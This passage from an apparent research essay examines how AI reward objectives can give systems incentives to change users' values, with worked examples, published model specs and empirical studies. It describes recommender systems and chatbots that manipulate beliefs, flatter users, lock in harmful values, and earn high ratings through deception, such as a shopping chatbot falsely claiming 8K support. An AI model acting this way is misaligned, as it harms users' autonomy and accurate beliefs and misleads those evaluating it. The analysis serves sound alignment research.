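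| Bob's values | System shows conspiracy theories | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −100 | 10 |
| Altered | 100 | −100 |

*Real-time reward* scores each step by the values the person holds at that step. Bob starts with his original values, so the first conspiracy theory scores −100. Each later one scores 100 because his values have changed by then. Over two steps, showing him theories totals 0 and doing nothing totals 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so influencing Bob scores higher if the interaction lasts at least three steps. Over ten steps, the totals are 800 and 100.

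This objective resembles the view that each year of a life goes well to the extent that the person likes it while living it. Some recommender systems, which choose what to show people online, come close to using this objective. Their developers train them to increase engagement over time, and each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

The objective requires numbers that are comparable between selves, so it has all the difficulties of putting Aneri's selves on one scale. One might object that if becoming a conspiracy theorist were so bad for Bob, his original self would have put a much larger number on it. But if the original Bob may raise his numbers to prevent the change, the altered Bob may raise his in response, and neither has a reason to stop.

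Even if the selves' numbers are comparable, maximizing real-time reward can lead a system to do something that every self opposes. In another of the paper's cases, a person's original self values a step at 5 if the system does nothing and at 0 if it influences him. For his altered self, the values are 25 and 20. Both selves want the system to do nothing, which would score 15 over three steps. But influencing him twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25, or 45. Carroll and colleagues think the system should respect the preference his selves share.

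In a similar case, Pettigrew's unhappy parent would approve of the nudge both before and after it, yet Pettigrew thinks the government shouldn't give it. Agreement between selves therefore seems decisive in the other case but not in this one. One could accept both verdicts by holding that a system needs a person's agreement before it changes them, but that this agreement isn't always enough.

### Letting one self judge every step

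Under *final reward*, the person's last self judges everything that happened. This is appealing because people often see more clearly in hindsight, but the system can raise its score by producing a self who approves. Reasoning from "I'll be glad I did it" has the same weakness. To maximize final reward, the system should influence Bob even if there is only one step, because the altered Bob will value that step at 100, while an unaltered Bob would value inaction at only 10.

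Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance between final reward and *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common way of training chatbots. People compare finished answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. An answer may flatter or mislead readers into liking it before they judge it. The resemblance depends on what counts as a step. If each word is a step, the reader judges the whole sequence at the end, as in final reward. If a whole answer is one step, the training looks short-sighted instead.

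*Initial reward* has the person's first self judge everything, much as in Parfit's present-aim theory. This protects the original Bob, but the system can still have a reason to influence people, even though changing their values can't change the score. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers record his values, then to maximize its score the system should keep him one, and turn him back if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob about his values again every few months might not help, because the system would have kept his answers the same. A therapy chatbot could similarly keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that a patient endorsed in the first session.

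Optimizing initial reward can also lead a system to change someone. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life. By his original values, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though the poet he becomes values each further step at −10. Derek's change in values doesn't raise the assistant's score; it is a side effect of giving him the life he wanted. Because the poet's opinion doesn't affect the score, the objective sets no limit on how miserable he could become.

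A present-aim theorist could accept this if Derek doesn't mind being unhappy later. But most people do mind, and a system that optimizes their present aims has to take that into account. If the developers record only that Derek wants to be a poet, they leave out part of what he wants now.

*Privileged reward* lets the developers pick any one self as the judge. Full-information theories and coherent extrapolated volition both fit this objective. It may work if the developers pick well, but the model has no rule for choosing. The person may also never be able to become the fully informed self, so no one can ask that self anything. Developers could try to infer its values from what actual people say and do, but they would first need to know how people's answers go wrong. Even if they picked the original Derek, the assistant would still turn him into someone else.

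### Keeping the person as they would have been

Another approach, *natural-shifts reward*, evaluates each step by the values of the self who would have existed at that time if the system had done nothing. If several selves were possible, it averages their values, weighted by probability. This gives the weight to something like predicted selves, and it allows for people who would have matured anyway. But it never counts the values of a self the person could have become only with the system's help. It also fails in Derek's case, because he would have stayed ambitious if left alone, so the objective still favours pushing him into poetry.

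*Constrained real-time reward* forbids the system from altering the person's development at all. Among the policies that remain, the system picks the one with the highest real-time reward. Pettigrew worried similarly about governments that shape what their citizens want, though he would have allowed some nudges that do so. The constraint protects both Bob and Derek. But in most of the paper's examples it leaves inaction as the only option, and it would stop a good tutor from getting a bored pupil to love mathematics.

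Both objectives depend on knowing what would have happened without the system, and there may be no clear answer to that. For a social media feed, researchers have compared it with chronological posts, random posts and no platform at all. A feed could have the same effect on someone's politics as random posts, and still make them angrier than they would have been with no account.

### Long and short planning horizons

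Influencing Bob benefits the system only if it plans at least three steps ahead, so one possible fix is to shorten its horizon. *Myopic reward* shortens it as far as possible, so that the present self judges the present step and the system ignores everything afterwards. The philosophical counterpart is an extreme near-bias, or Carlsmith's imagined person who trusts only their present self.

Carroll and colleagues prove a result that explains the appeal of short horizons. It covers cases with two selves, no randomness, and a change that the system can cause but not undo. If the best average reward per step is higher after the change than without it, every policy that is optimal under real-time reward changes the person, given a long enough horizon. The reward lost in making the change is limited, while the gain grows with each step, so even a small gain per step is eventually enough. For example,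 if changing someone loses 1,000 in total reward and then earns an extra 2 per step, the gain makes up the loss after 500 steps.

But some kinds of influence need no planning. Clickbait gets more clicks now but makes users lose trust in the system's recommendations. A system that plans one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead takes the loss of trust into account. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning horizons. But a system that plans far enough ahead to give up clickbait might also discover how to make people addicted. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which influencing someone is best whenever the system plans an odd number of steps ahead, and never when it plans an even number.

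It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. Suppose a video site chooses one video at a time, always picking the one it predicts will lead to the longest total viewing session. If the developers keep retraining it on the resulting sessions, it can end up with the same policy as a system that plans the whole session. And a myopic system doesn't protect people who have already changed. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist today, the best next step for such a system is to show him another theory.

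### Requiring every self to agree

The last of the eight objectives, which Carroll and colleagues call *ParetoUD*, takes every self's evaluation into account instead of choosing between selves. A policy is acceptable only if every self the system could bring about considers it at least as good as doing nothing. The system must then pick an acceptable policy, but it can't pick one if another acceptable policy is better for some self and worse for none.

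The rule works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The system could persuade Taylor to do either. Taylor's undecided self, cook self and teacher self disagree about which career is best, but they all think that staying stuck is worst. So the system should persuade Taylor to choose one of the careers, though the rule doesn't determine which.

Such agreement is rare. By the original Bob's values, ten steps of inaction are worth 100, and each conspiracy theory would lower that total by 110. By the altered Bob's values, each one would raise the total by 200. The original Bob therefore vetoes every policy except inaction. That is the right result for Bob, but it means any self with a strong enough objection can block a change, however much the other selves would benefit.

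Selves who may never exist also have a veto. If a tutoring system could turn a child into someone who hated learning, that possible future self could veto the lessons. A more powerful system can bring about more selves, so the rule would tend to allow it to do less.

Even unanimous approval from a person's possible selves doesn't guarantee a good result. Suppose a man would be unhappy as a parent, but all of his possible selves prefer parenthood. An AI system that followed their unanimous judgment would have to talk him into adopting.

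### What the numbers leave out

The table shows what each objective recommends if Bob starts with his original values. It assumes that the system plans many steps ahead under every objective except myopic reward, and that the developers pick the original self under privileged reward.

| Objective | Who judges each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The self living through it | Influence | Leave alone |
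| Final | The last self | Influence | Influence until the last step |
| Initial | The first self | Leave alone | Influence |
| Privileged | One chosen self | Leave alone | Influence |
| Natural-shifts | The self who would exist without the system | Leave alone | Influence |
| Constrained real-time | The self living through it, if the system doesn't change the person's development | Leave alone | Leave alone |
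| Myopic | The present self, for the present step only | Leave alone | Influence |
| ParetoUD | Every possible self | Leave alone | Leave alone |

Optimizing final reward gives an odd result for Derek. The assistant keeps him writing until the last step and then lets him stop, so that when he looks back, he is ambitious again and approves of having been a poet.

Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD keep the system from influencing either man, but they also keep it from nudging Diana. She is tired and scrolling on the couch, and her AI trainer could nudge her to work out. While tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once she has exercised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and will resent it. Carroll and colleagues give her two selves the same numbers as Bob's, so any objective based only on those numbers must treat Diana and Bob alike. But many people would want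 the system to nudge her and not to show him conspiracy theories.

Pettigrew's weighted average, which is not among the eight, has the same limitation. Over ten steps, the original Bob values a life full of conspiracy theories at −1,000, and the altered Bob values it at 1,000. If the altered Bob has weight *w*, that life scores 2,000*w* − 1,000. Inaction scores 100, since the altered Bob then never exists. Under this average, the system should influence Bob if *w* is more than 0.55. Weighting his selves by how long they last would give the altered one 0.9. A discount for lost connectedness might bring *w* low enough to protect him, but the same weights for Diana would also stop the trainer from nudging her.

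Carroll and colleagues also doubt that weights and values can be cleanly separated. When the original Bob assigns −100 to a conspiracy theory, he may already have considered how happy he would be as a conspiracy theorist and decided that this happiness doesn't matter much.

Bob and Diana seem to differ in how they change. He comes to believe things that are probably false, while she gets some exercise. That fits the earlier suggestion that people should endorse kinds of change rather than particular future selves. But in this model, the selves value actions and states of the world and can't directly value a change from one self to another. Carroll and colleagues call this a limitation, but they don't conclude that the problem is hopeless, since people often help friends whose preferences change, in ways that both find acceptable, without a theory of what is optimal.

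### A person instead of a series of selves

All eight objectives treat a person as a series of selves, and differ in which selves' evaluations they use. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from their values and reasons. If so, a person is not a series of selves whose preferences a system should add up. When Alice asks for fast food, she can say whether the reason for her earlier request still holds.

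Brink made a related point when he took the whole person to be the one who chooses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences can't be the target for an AI system with a broad range of tasks, because preferences change and depend on context. They think the system should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. A good assistant might remind Alice why she made her first request and ask whether anything has changed, but it wouldn't soothe her worries to make her easier to please.

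This makes it easier to explain what goes wrong with Bob, since a standard for assistants can forbid misleading people regardless of what they think of it afterwards. But the question of weights remains. If Alice hears the reminder and still wants the burger, some people will think a good assistant orders it, and others will think it keeps its promise. Anyone writing the standard has to decide, as Parfit's Russian nobleman and his wife did, how far an earlier request binds a later self.

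Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest a way to remove some incentives for influence. A system that adds up its rewards across all the instructions it receives has an incentive to steer users towards instructions that are easier to carry out. They propose a system that would rank outcomes against each other only if they involve the same sequence of instructions, so it would have no steady tendency to steer users from one sequence to another. One could try the same with selves, by building a system that doesn't rank outcomes against each other if the user's values develop differently in them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to build such systems at scale.

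### Limits on how a system may change people

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build directly on the changing-reward model. They complain that ParetoUD collapses into inaction, which is somewhat too strong, since in Taylor's case the rule requires the system to act. In their own proposal, the system tries to increase the person's well-being over the whole period, which it can only estimate, and it must respect five constraints:

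- It must not create too much conflict between the person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values.
- The person must not be too dissatisfied, by their values at the end of the period, with how things went.
- It may move the person's preferences only so far, and only so fast, from where they would have been under some baseline.
- It must not be expected to make the beliefs behind the person's preferences less accurate.
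- The less certain it is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

These constraints can distinguish Bob from Diana because the model represents people's beliefs separately from their preferences. The altered Bob would approve of what happened to him, so the constraint on dissatisfaction wouldn't protect him, but the one on accurate beliefs would. Diana's trainer doesn't need to mislead her about anything. The constraint on dissatisfaction would probably give Derek some protection, provided he is still an unhappy poet when the period ends.

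The constraint on beliefs covers only factual errors, so it wouldn't apply to a chatbot that made people more lenient about nepotism without telling them anything false. Only the limit on how far preferences may move would clearly restrict it, and that limit applies equally to good and bad changes. Kanwal and Tran suggest choosing the baseline to fit the setting, for example by comparing an AI tutor with a human one, and they acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable for someone with an addiction. They don't specify the thresholds, the baseline or how to measure each quantity, so developers would still have to make many of the choices that the eight objectives make for them.

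The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes a framework in which Klassen and colleagues assess how satisfied each member of a group is over a whole course of events instead of after each output. If the group were one person's selves, a system could try to treat each of them acceptably over a lifetime without pleasing all of them at every step. It would still need to decide which possible selves count.

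A system also has to establish that there are two selves before it weighs them against each other. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs within and between sessions. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions gave a different answer to the same pair between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair, and they were less consistent on harder pairs. Some seemed to consider fewer facts about the patients over time. Others seemed to vary their answers at random, perhaps because they were tired or distracted.

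Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow a person's earlier answer, their later one, some combination or neither. If the person changed their mind after thinking about the matter, there is a case for following the later answer. If they were distracted, neither answer reveals new values. In the changing-reward model, a self's values are whatever the developers' method measures at the time, so a poor method could mistake an afternoon's tiredness for a new self and give weight to that self's judgments.

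Telling good influence from bad in practice is just as hard. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, includes instructions for deciding whether a conversation distorted someone's values or helped them develop. Signs of distortion include users later saying that the AI talked them into a moral position, or resenting that they deferred to it. Users must also connect their regret to what the AI said or did. These criteria avoid treating every change of mind as manipulation, but they rely on the later self to complain, so they would miss a conspiracy theorist who was as contented as the altered Bob.

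## How AI systems are directed toward what people would endorse

AI developers have to decide what their systems should do when a user asks for something the user may later regret, even though philosophers haven't agreed on which self should judge. Some developers publish their rules.

### Rules that developers publish

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long description of how the company wants them to behave. Joe Carlsmith, who imagined galaxy Joe, is one of its two lead authors. *Claude's Constitution* lists five things Claude should consider when it helps someone: what the person is asking for, the goals behind the request, the standards they take for granted, their right to make decisions about their own life, and their wellbeing, including their long-term flourishing.

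The first three concern what the present user wants. Someone who asks for help with one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though it need not fix them. This is much like handing Fred box B. Concern for wellbeing also takes the user's later selves into account. Claude should not flatter users, or encourage them to rely on it when that isn't in their interest. Reliance is acceptable if "a person would endorse [it] on reflection". A user who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve.

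Askell and colleagues also say that Claude should not assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and should ask when a request is ambiguous. If Claude disagrees with how a user wants to fix a bug, it can say so but should then do it the user's way. In Yudkowsky's terms, Claude may act on wishes at short distance, which the user would readily agree to once someone explained them. It can raise more distant wishes but should mostly leave the decision to the user.

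Some of the guidance doesn't depend on any self's approval. To support people's long-term wellbeing without imposing its own idea of what is good for them, Claude can draw on what people have learned about being a good presence in someone's life. People often see flattery and manipulation as corrosive, and moralizing as disrespectful. This approach resembles the standard for a good assistant that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed, and it can protect even a user who has come to enjoy flattery.

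The phrase "on reflection" does not specify which self reflects. Suppose a man starts asking Claude to write his letters to his daughter. At first, if he had thought about it, he would have said that he ought to write them himself. Two years later he has lost the habit and is content with the arrangement. If Claude considers only what he would endorse now, he would endorse his reliance because it has changed him. Asking whether people are better off "as judged by themselves" has the same weakness. Claude could instead consider what he would have endorsed at the start, but that might hold him to a view he has good reason to give up.

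OpenAI publishes its rules in its Model Spec, which it reorganized in October 2026 around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and human agency. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions, so they need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to handle situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This is close to Viganò's view that we should protect what any later self would need, without trying to predict what that self will value.

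The new version also covers how a model should use past conversations and stored memories to understand what someone wants. Memory gives a user's past selves some influence. If a woman said in March that she was trying to stop drinking, and asks for cocktail recipes in August, an assistant that remembers this has to decide whether to bring it up, and what to do if she says she has changed her mind.

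OpenAI's earlier *Model Spec* (2025) warned against misunderstanding a request, as when a user asks an assistant to clean up their desktop and it deletes everything. It also distinguished fixed rules from defaults that users or developers can override. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. If users can override the new defaults on human agency as they could the old ones, the present user can switch off a protection meant partly for their later selves.

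### Ratings at the time and regret afterwards

Developers also train models on people's ratings, which may reward behaviour that the written rules discourage. *Who's in Charge?* examines this possibility in conversations between Claude and its users, looking for three risks: that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs about reality, that Claude would make the user's value judgments for them, and that Claude would take over actions that ought to express the user's values. The researchers had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations from about a week in December 2025, shortly before Anthropic published the constitution.

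Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

To see whether users liked such conversations, the researchers examined a separate sample of over 500,000 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Some people may want to hand over certain decisions, so this doesn't prove that the users were making a mistake. The ratings also covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated different answers.

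The researchers then looked for signs that the harm had happened. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Ratings were well below average where there were signs that users had acted against their own values, partly because regret was one of the main signs the researchers looked for. But ratings were still above average where users had come to believe something false, and most of these users expressed continued belief and no regret. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators.

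Some real users are therefore like Bob, and a developer who measured later regret instead of immediate ratings would miss most of them. To detect false beliefs, the developer needs a standard of accuracy that doesn't depend on whether the user is satisfied. Even regret is hard to observe, since the study could detect it only if a user expressed it in the same conversation.

Developers often train a *preference model* to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its scores to train the assistant. They don't usually train directly on users' thumbs up. The researchers tested a preference model on 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over a user's judgment. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and had the preference model pick from larger and larger sets of them. Giving it more answers to choose from didn't substantially change the share of picks that took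 over the user's judgment. The preference model neither favored such answers, as users apparently did, nor penalized them.

### Showing the consequences before asking for a rating

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, try letting people see the simulated consequences of an AI's answer before they rate it. They argue that a person who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and that the advice itself can distort the prediction. For example, a shopping assistant that exaggerates a television's features can earn a high rating before the television arrives.

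They define how well things go for the person after the conversation as

*U* = Σ γ<sup>t</sup> × *r*(*s*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>; *θ*)

where *s*<sub>t</sub> is the state of the world at time *t*, *a*<sub>t</sub> is what the person does, *θ* is the person's preferences, and *r* is how good the result is by those preferences. The number γ sets how much later moments count, so someone who believes in temporal neutrality would set it to 1. An immediate rating reflects the value of *U* that the person expects given their beliefs after the conversation, which the assistant can influence. A hindsight rating instead reflects outcomes drawn from a model of the world that hasn't seen the conversation. That model may be wrong, but the assistant can't improve its rating by misleading it.

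In the main experiment, a chatbot helped simulated shoppers choose among three products. The chatbot could see each product's price and eight features, but the shoppers had to ask about them. A larger language model played the shoppers. It chose a product and then compared two versions of the service, either immediately or after learning more about what it had bought. The researchers trained one chatbot on each kind of feedback, using 10,000 comparisons for each task.

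Each shopper received a score under a fixed rule: 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A shopper who paid $800 when the cheapest suitable television cost $600 scored 0.75. As training on immediate feedback continued, the shoppers' satisfaction rose while their average score fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback falsely told a shopper that two televisions had the 8K resolution the shopper needed, while the chatbot trained with hindsight said that none did.

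The researchers then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Feedback used in training | Rating before (1 to 5) | Rating after (1 to 5) | Average purchase score | Share who regretted buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

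People liked the two chatbots about equally at first, so immediate ratings alone would have given a developer no reason to prefer the honest one. The researchers measured regret by whether buyers chose to return the product.

The method corrects for cases where the AI has misinformed the person judging it, but it's unclear whether it also corrects for cases where the AI has changed what that person wants. Liang and colleagues keep the person's preferences, *θ*, fixed, and in their human study they assigned each participant a requirement, so participants had no chance to change what they wanted. But a rater who sees the simulated outcome has usually also seen the conversation. If a chatbot had persuaded a shopper that she didn't care about resolution, she might rate a poor television highly even though she knew what she had bought.

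Simulation has an advantage over waiting for real hindsight, because people can see an outcome without living through the change it would cause. Suppose Aneri asks a careers chatbot whether to join the police, and the developers simulate the contented officer she would become. If they rate that outcome by her present values, police work is worth 2 to her. This amounts to asking her present self, better informed about the job, much as Sobel recommends. If they instead ask a language model to play the officer and rate the advice, police work is worth 18. The chatbot can then earn a higher rating by producing an officer who approves. So developers who use simulated hindsight for choices like hers still have to decide whose values the rater should apply.

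### Telling a change of mind from noise

A later rating is useful only if it reflects something more lasting than the rater's mood. A study by Keswani and colleagues suggests how hard this is to establish. Participants chose between pairs of hypothetical kidney patients, each described by eight attributes, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. They judged 60 pairs in each of three to five sessions, over up to two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session so that the researchers could measure how often people contradicted themselves.

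These inconsistencies make people harder to predict. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session and checked how well each person's models agreed across sessions. They then compared 147 people whose answers and models were both relatively stable with 153 for whom both were relatively unstable. Neural networks trained on each person's own choices made more mistakes about the unstable group, with an error rate 16 percentage points higher under one method. A language model trained on everyone's choices did worse overall, but the gap between the groups was only 5 points. Predictions for the unstable group also tended to get worse as more time passed after training.

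Some of this error is unavoidable. If a person departs from their usual answer to a pair 20% of the time, a system that always predicts the usual answer will be wrong just as often. Those mistakes don't show that the system has misunderstood what the person values.

To separate real changes from noise, Keswani and colleagues looked at how many attributes each person seemed to use and how the importance of each one shifted. Some people, mostly those with stable answers, came to rely on fewer attributes. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have got tired and taken a shortcut. People in the unstable group kept using many attributes but changed how much weight they gave them. They also answered faster than another group whose answers varied but whose models stayed stable, which suggests they thought less carefully. The researchers conclude that choices alone can't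 show why someone changed, and that researchers should also ask people for their reasons.

The repeated pairs could help a little. A person's values are unlikely to change within one session, so inconsistency within a session roughly measures noise. If someone gave conflicting answers 10% of the time within sessions and 18% of the time between them, something beyond ordinary noise would probably explain the difference, but it could still be a bad night's sleep rather than a change in values.

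Each technical remedy suits only one kind of change in a person's answers. Giving recent answers more weight helps when the person has changed their mind, but not when they are tired. Averaging the answers cancels out noise, but if the person has changed their mind, it produces a compromise they may never have accepted.

### Asking people which value is wiser

Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman developed a method for asking people directly about their reasons. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), a chatbot interviews people about how an AI should respond in a difficult situation, such as when a Christian girl is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in order to choose well, and turns the answer into a short description of a value. Other participants then read about someone who moved from one value to another and judge whether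 that person became wiser. The researchers combine these judgments into a *moral graph*, in which arrows lead from values to those that people consider wiser.

In a trial, 500 Americans used this process on three divisive questions. About 89% felt that it represented them well, and about the same share thought the resulting graph was fair, even if others hadn't judged their value the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had looked for advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had given those people extra weight in advance.

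The method asks people to assess changes, which the selves in Carroll and colleagues' model can't do. A moral graph could therefore distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. Most people would presumably deny that Bob became wiser by adopting a conspiracy theory, but might well say that Diana became wiser by learning to ignore her reluctance to exercise.

But the judges are mostly other people, so a user whose values differ from those at the top of the graph may get advice shaped by what strangers consider wise. It is hard to argue that this serves the user's own reflective interests unless the user agrees with those strangers. The graph also has the weakness of stepwise endorsement. If people think the second value is wiser than the first, and the third wiser than the second, a path leads from the first to the third even if nobody compared them. Gandhi's pills show why it would be worth asking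 people to compare the first and third directly, though they may reject the third because they haven't yet understood the second. People who have made a change may also call it wisdom because it changed what they count as wise, as the altruist would after reading the novel that turns people into egoists.

### Consulting a simulated future self

A chatbot can also play the user's future self. Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues, including Hal Hershfield, built one called Future You for people aged 18 to 30. Users describe their lives and what they hope for, and the system invents memories that connect their present to a life at sixty. It then answers their questions as that older person, beside a picture of them made to look older. In the 2024 study of 344 people, those who used it reported less anxiety afterwards and felt more connected to their future selves.

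That may well help people who neglect their future, but as with the students about to graduate, feeling more connected to a later self is different from having more in common with it. The system also starts from what the user hopes for, so it presents only one of many possible future selves, and a flattering one. A sixty-year-old self whose plans had failed might give more useful advice.

A simulated future self's judgment can count as evidence if the simulation is accurate. A language model trained on what many retired people have said might predict better than Fernando how pensioners in his position feel about giving money to charity. Its advice would then deserve as much trust as its record of predicting such people justifies. If it made up the older Fernando's opinions to fit what he typed this afternoon, it would mostly present his current views as those of his older self.

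It is much harder to see how a simulation could have constitutive weight. When the retired Fernando wants the money for his children, his wanting it may help make it good for him to keep it. A chatbot's output expressing the same wish is at best evidence of what he will want. If the simulation and the real man disagree about what he wants, we should follow the real man. Even a perfect simulation would only show Fernando his older self's view, and he would still have to decide how much weight to give it against his own.

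A single simulation would be misleading for a choice like Aneri's, because each possible self may be glad of the choice that produced her. Aneri would do better to ask both possible selves about an ordinary week at work. A police recruiter, for example, could push her towards the job by simulating only one of them, without telling her anything false.

### Limiting how people change

Under *constructive alignment*, Kanwal and Tran's approach, developers govern how a system changes what people want instead of choosing one set of preferences as a fixed target. Their constraint on dissatisfaction relies on the judgment of the person's last self, so on its own it would have the same weakness as final reward. The limits on influence help by keeping that self fairly close to who the person would otherwise have been. Kanwal and Tran also mention that approval could be required over a period of time,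 which would make it harder for a system to pass by winning approval at one good moment.

The limits on influence are hard to get right. At each step, Kanwal and Tran measure the distance between the preferences people would be expected to have with the system and those they would have under the baseline. They cap both the distance at each step and the total over all steps. Suppose each step is a day, the daily cap is above 5, and the cap on the total is 50. A tutor that gives a pupil a lasting love of mathematics, 1 unit away from the baseline, adds 1 to the total every day and exceeds the cap after 50 days. A campaign that moves a voter by 5 units for the seven days before an election, and whose effect then wears off, adds only 35, so it is allowed.

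Using a human tutor as the baseline would help if a good tutor would have had the same effect, since the distance would then be zero. The constraint on accurate beliefs might also stop the campaign if the campaign relied on falsehoods. But the example shows that the total penalizes a change more the longer it lasts, and good changes are often meant to last. The paper leaves open how to measure distance, so a developer could count only the movement from one step to the next. The tutor's influence would then count once, when the pupil's preferences changed.

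Kanwal and Tran think the requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows. An assistant used once to convert a recipe needs no model of the user's future values, but a companion that talks to the same person every evening for years does need one. Its developers would have to estimate who that person would have become without the companion.
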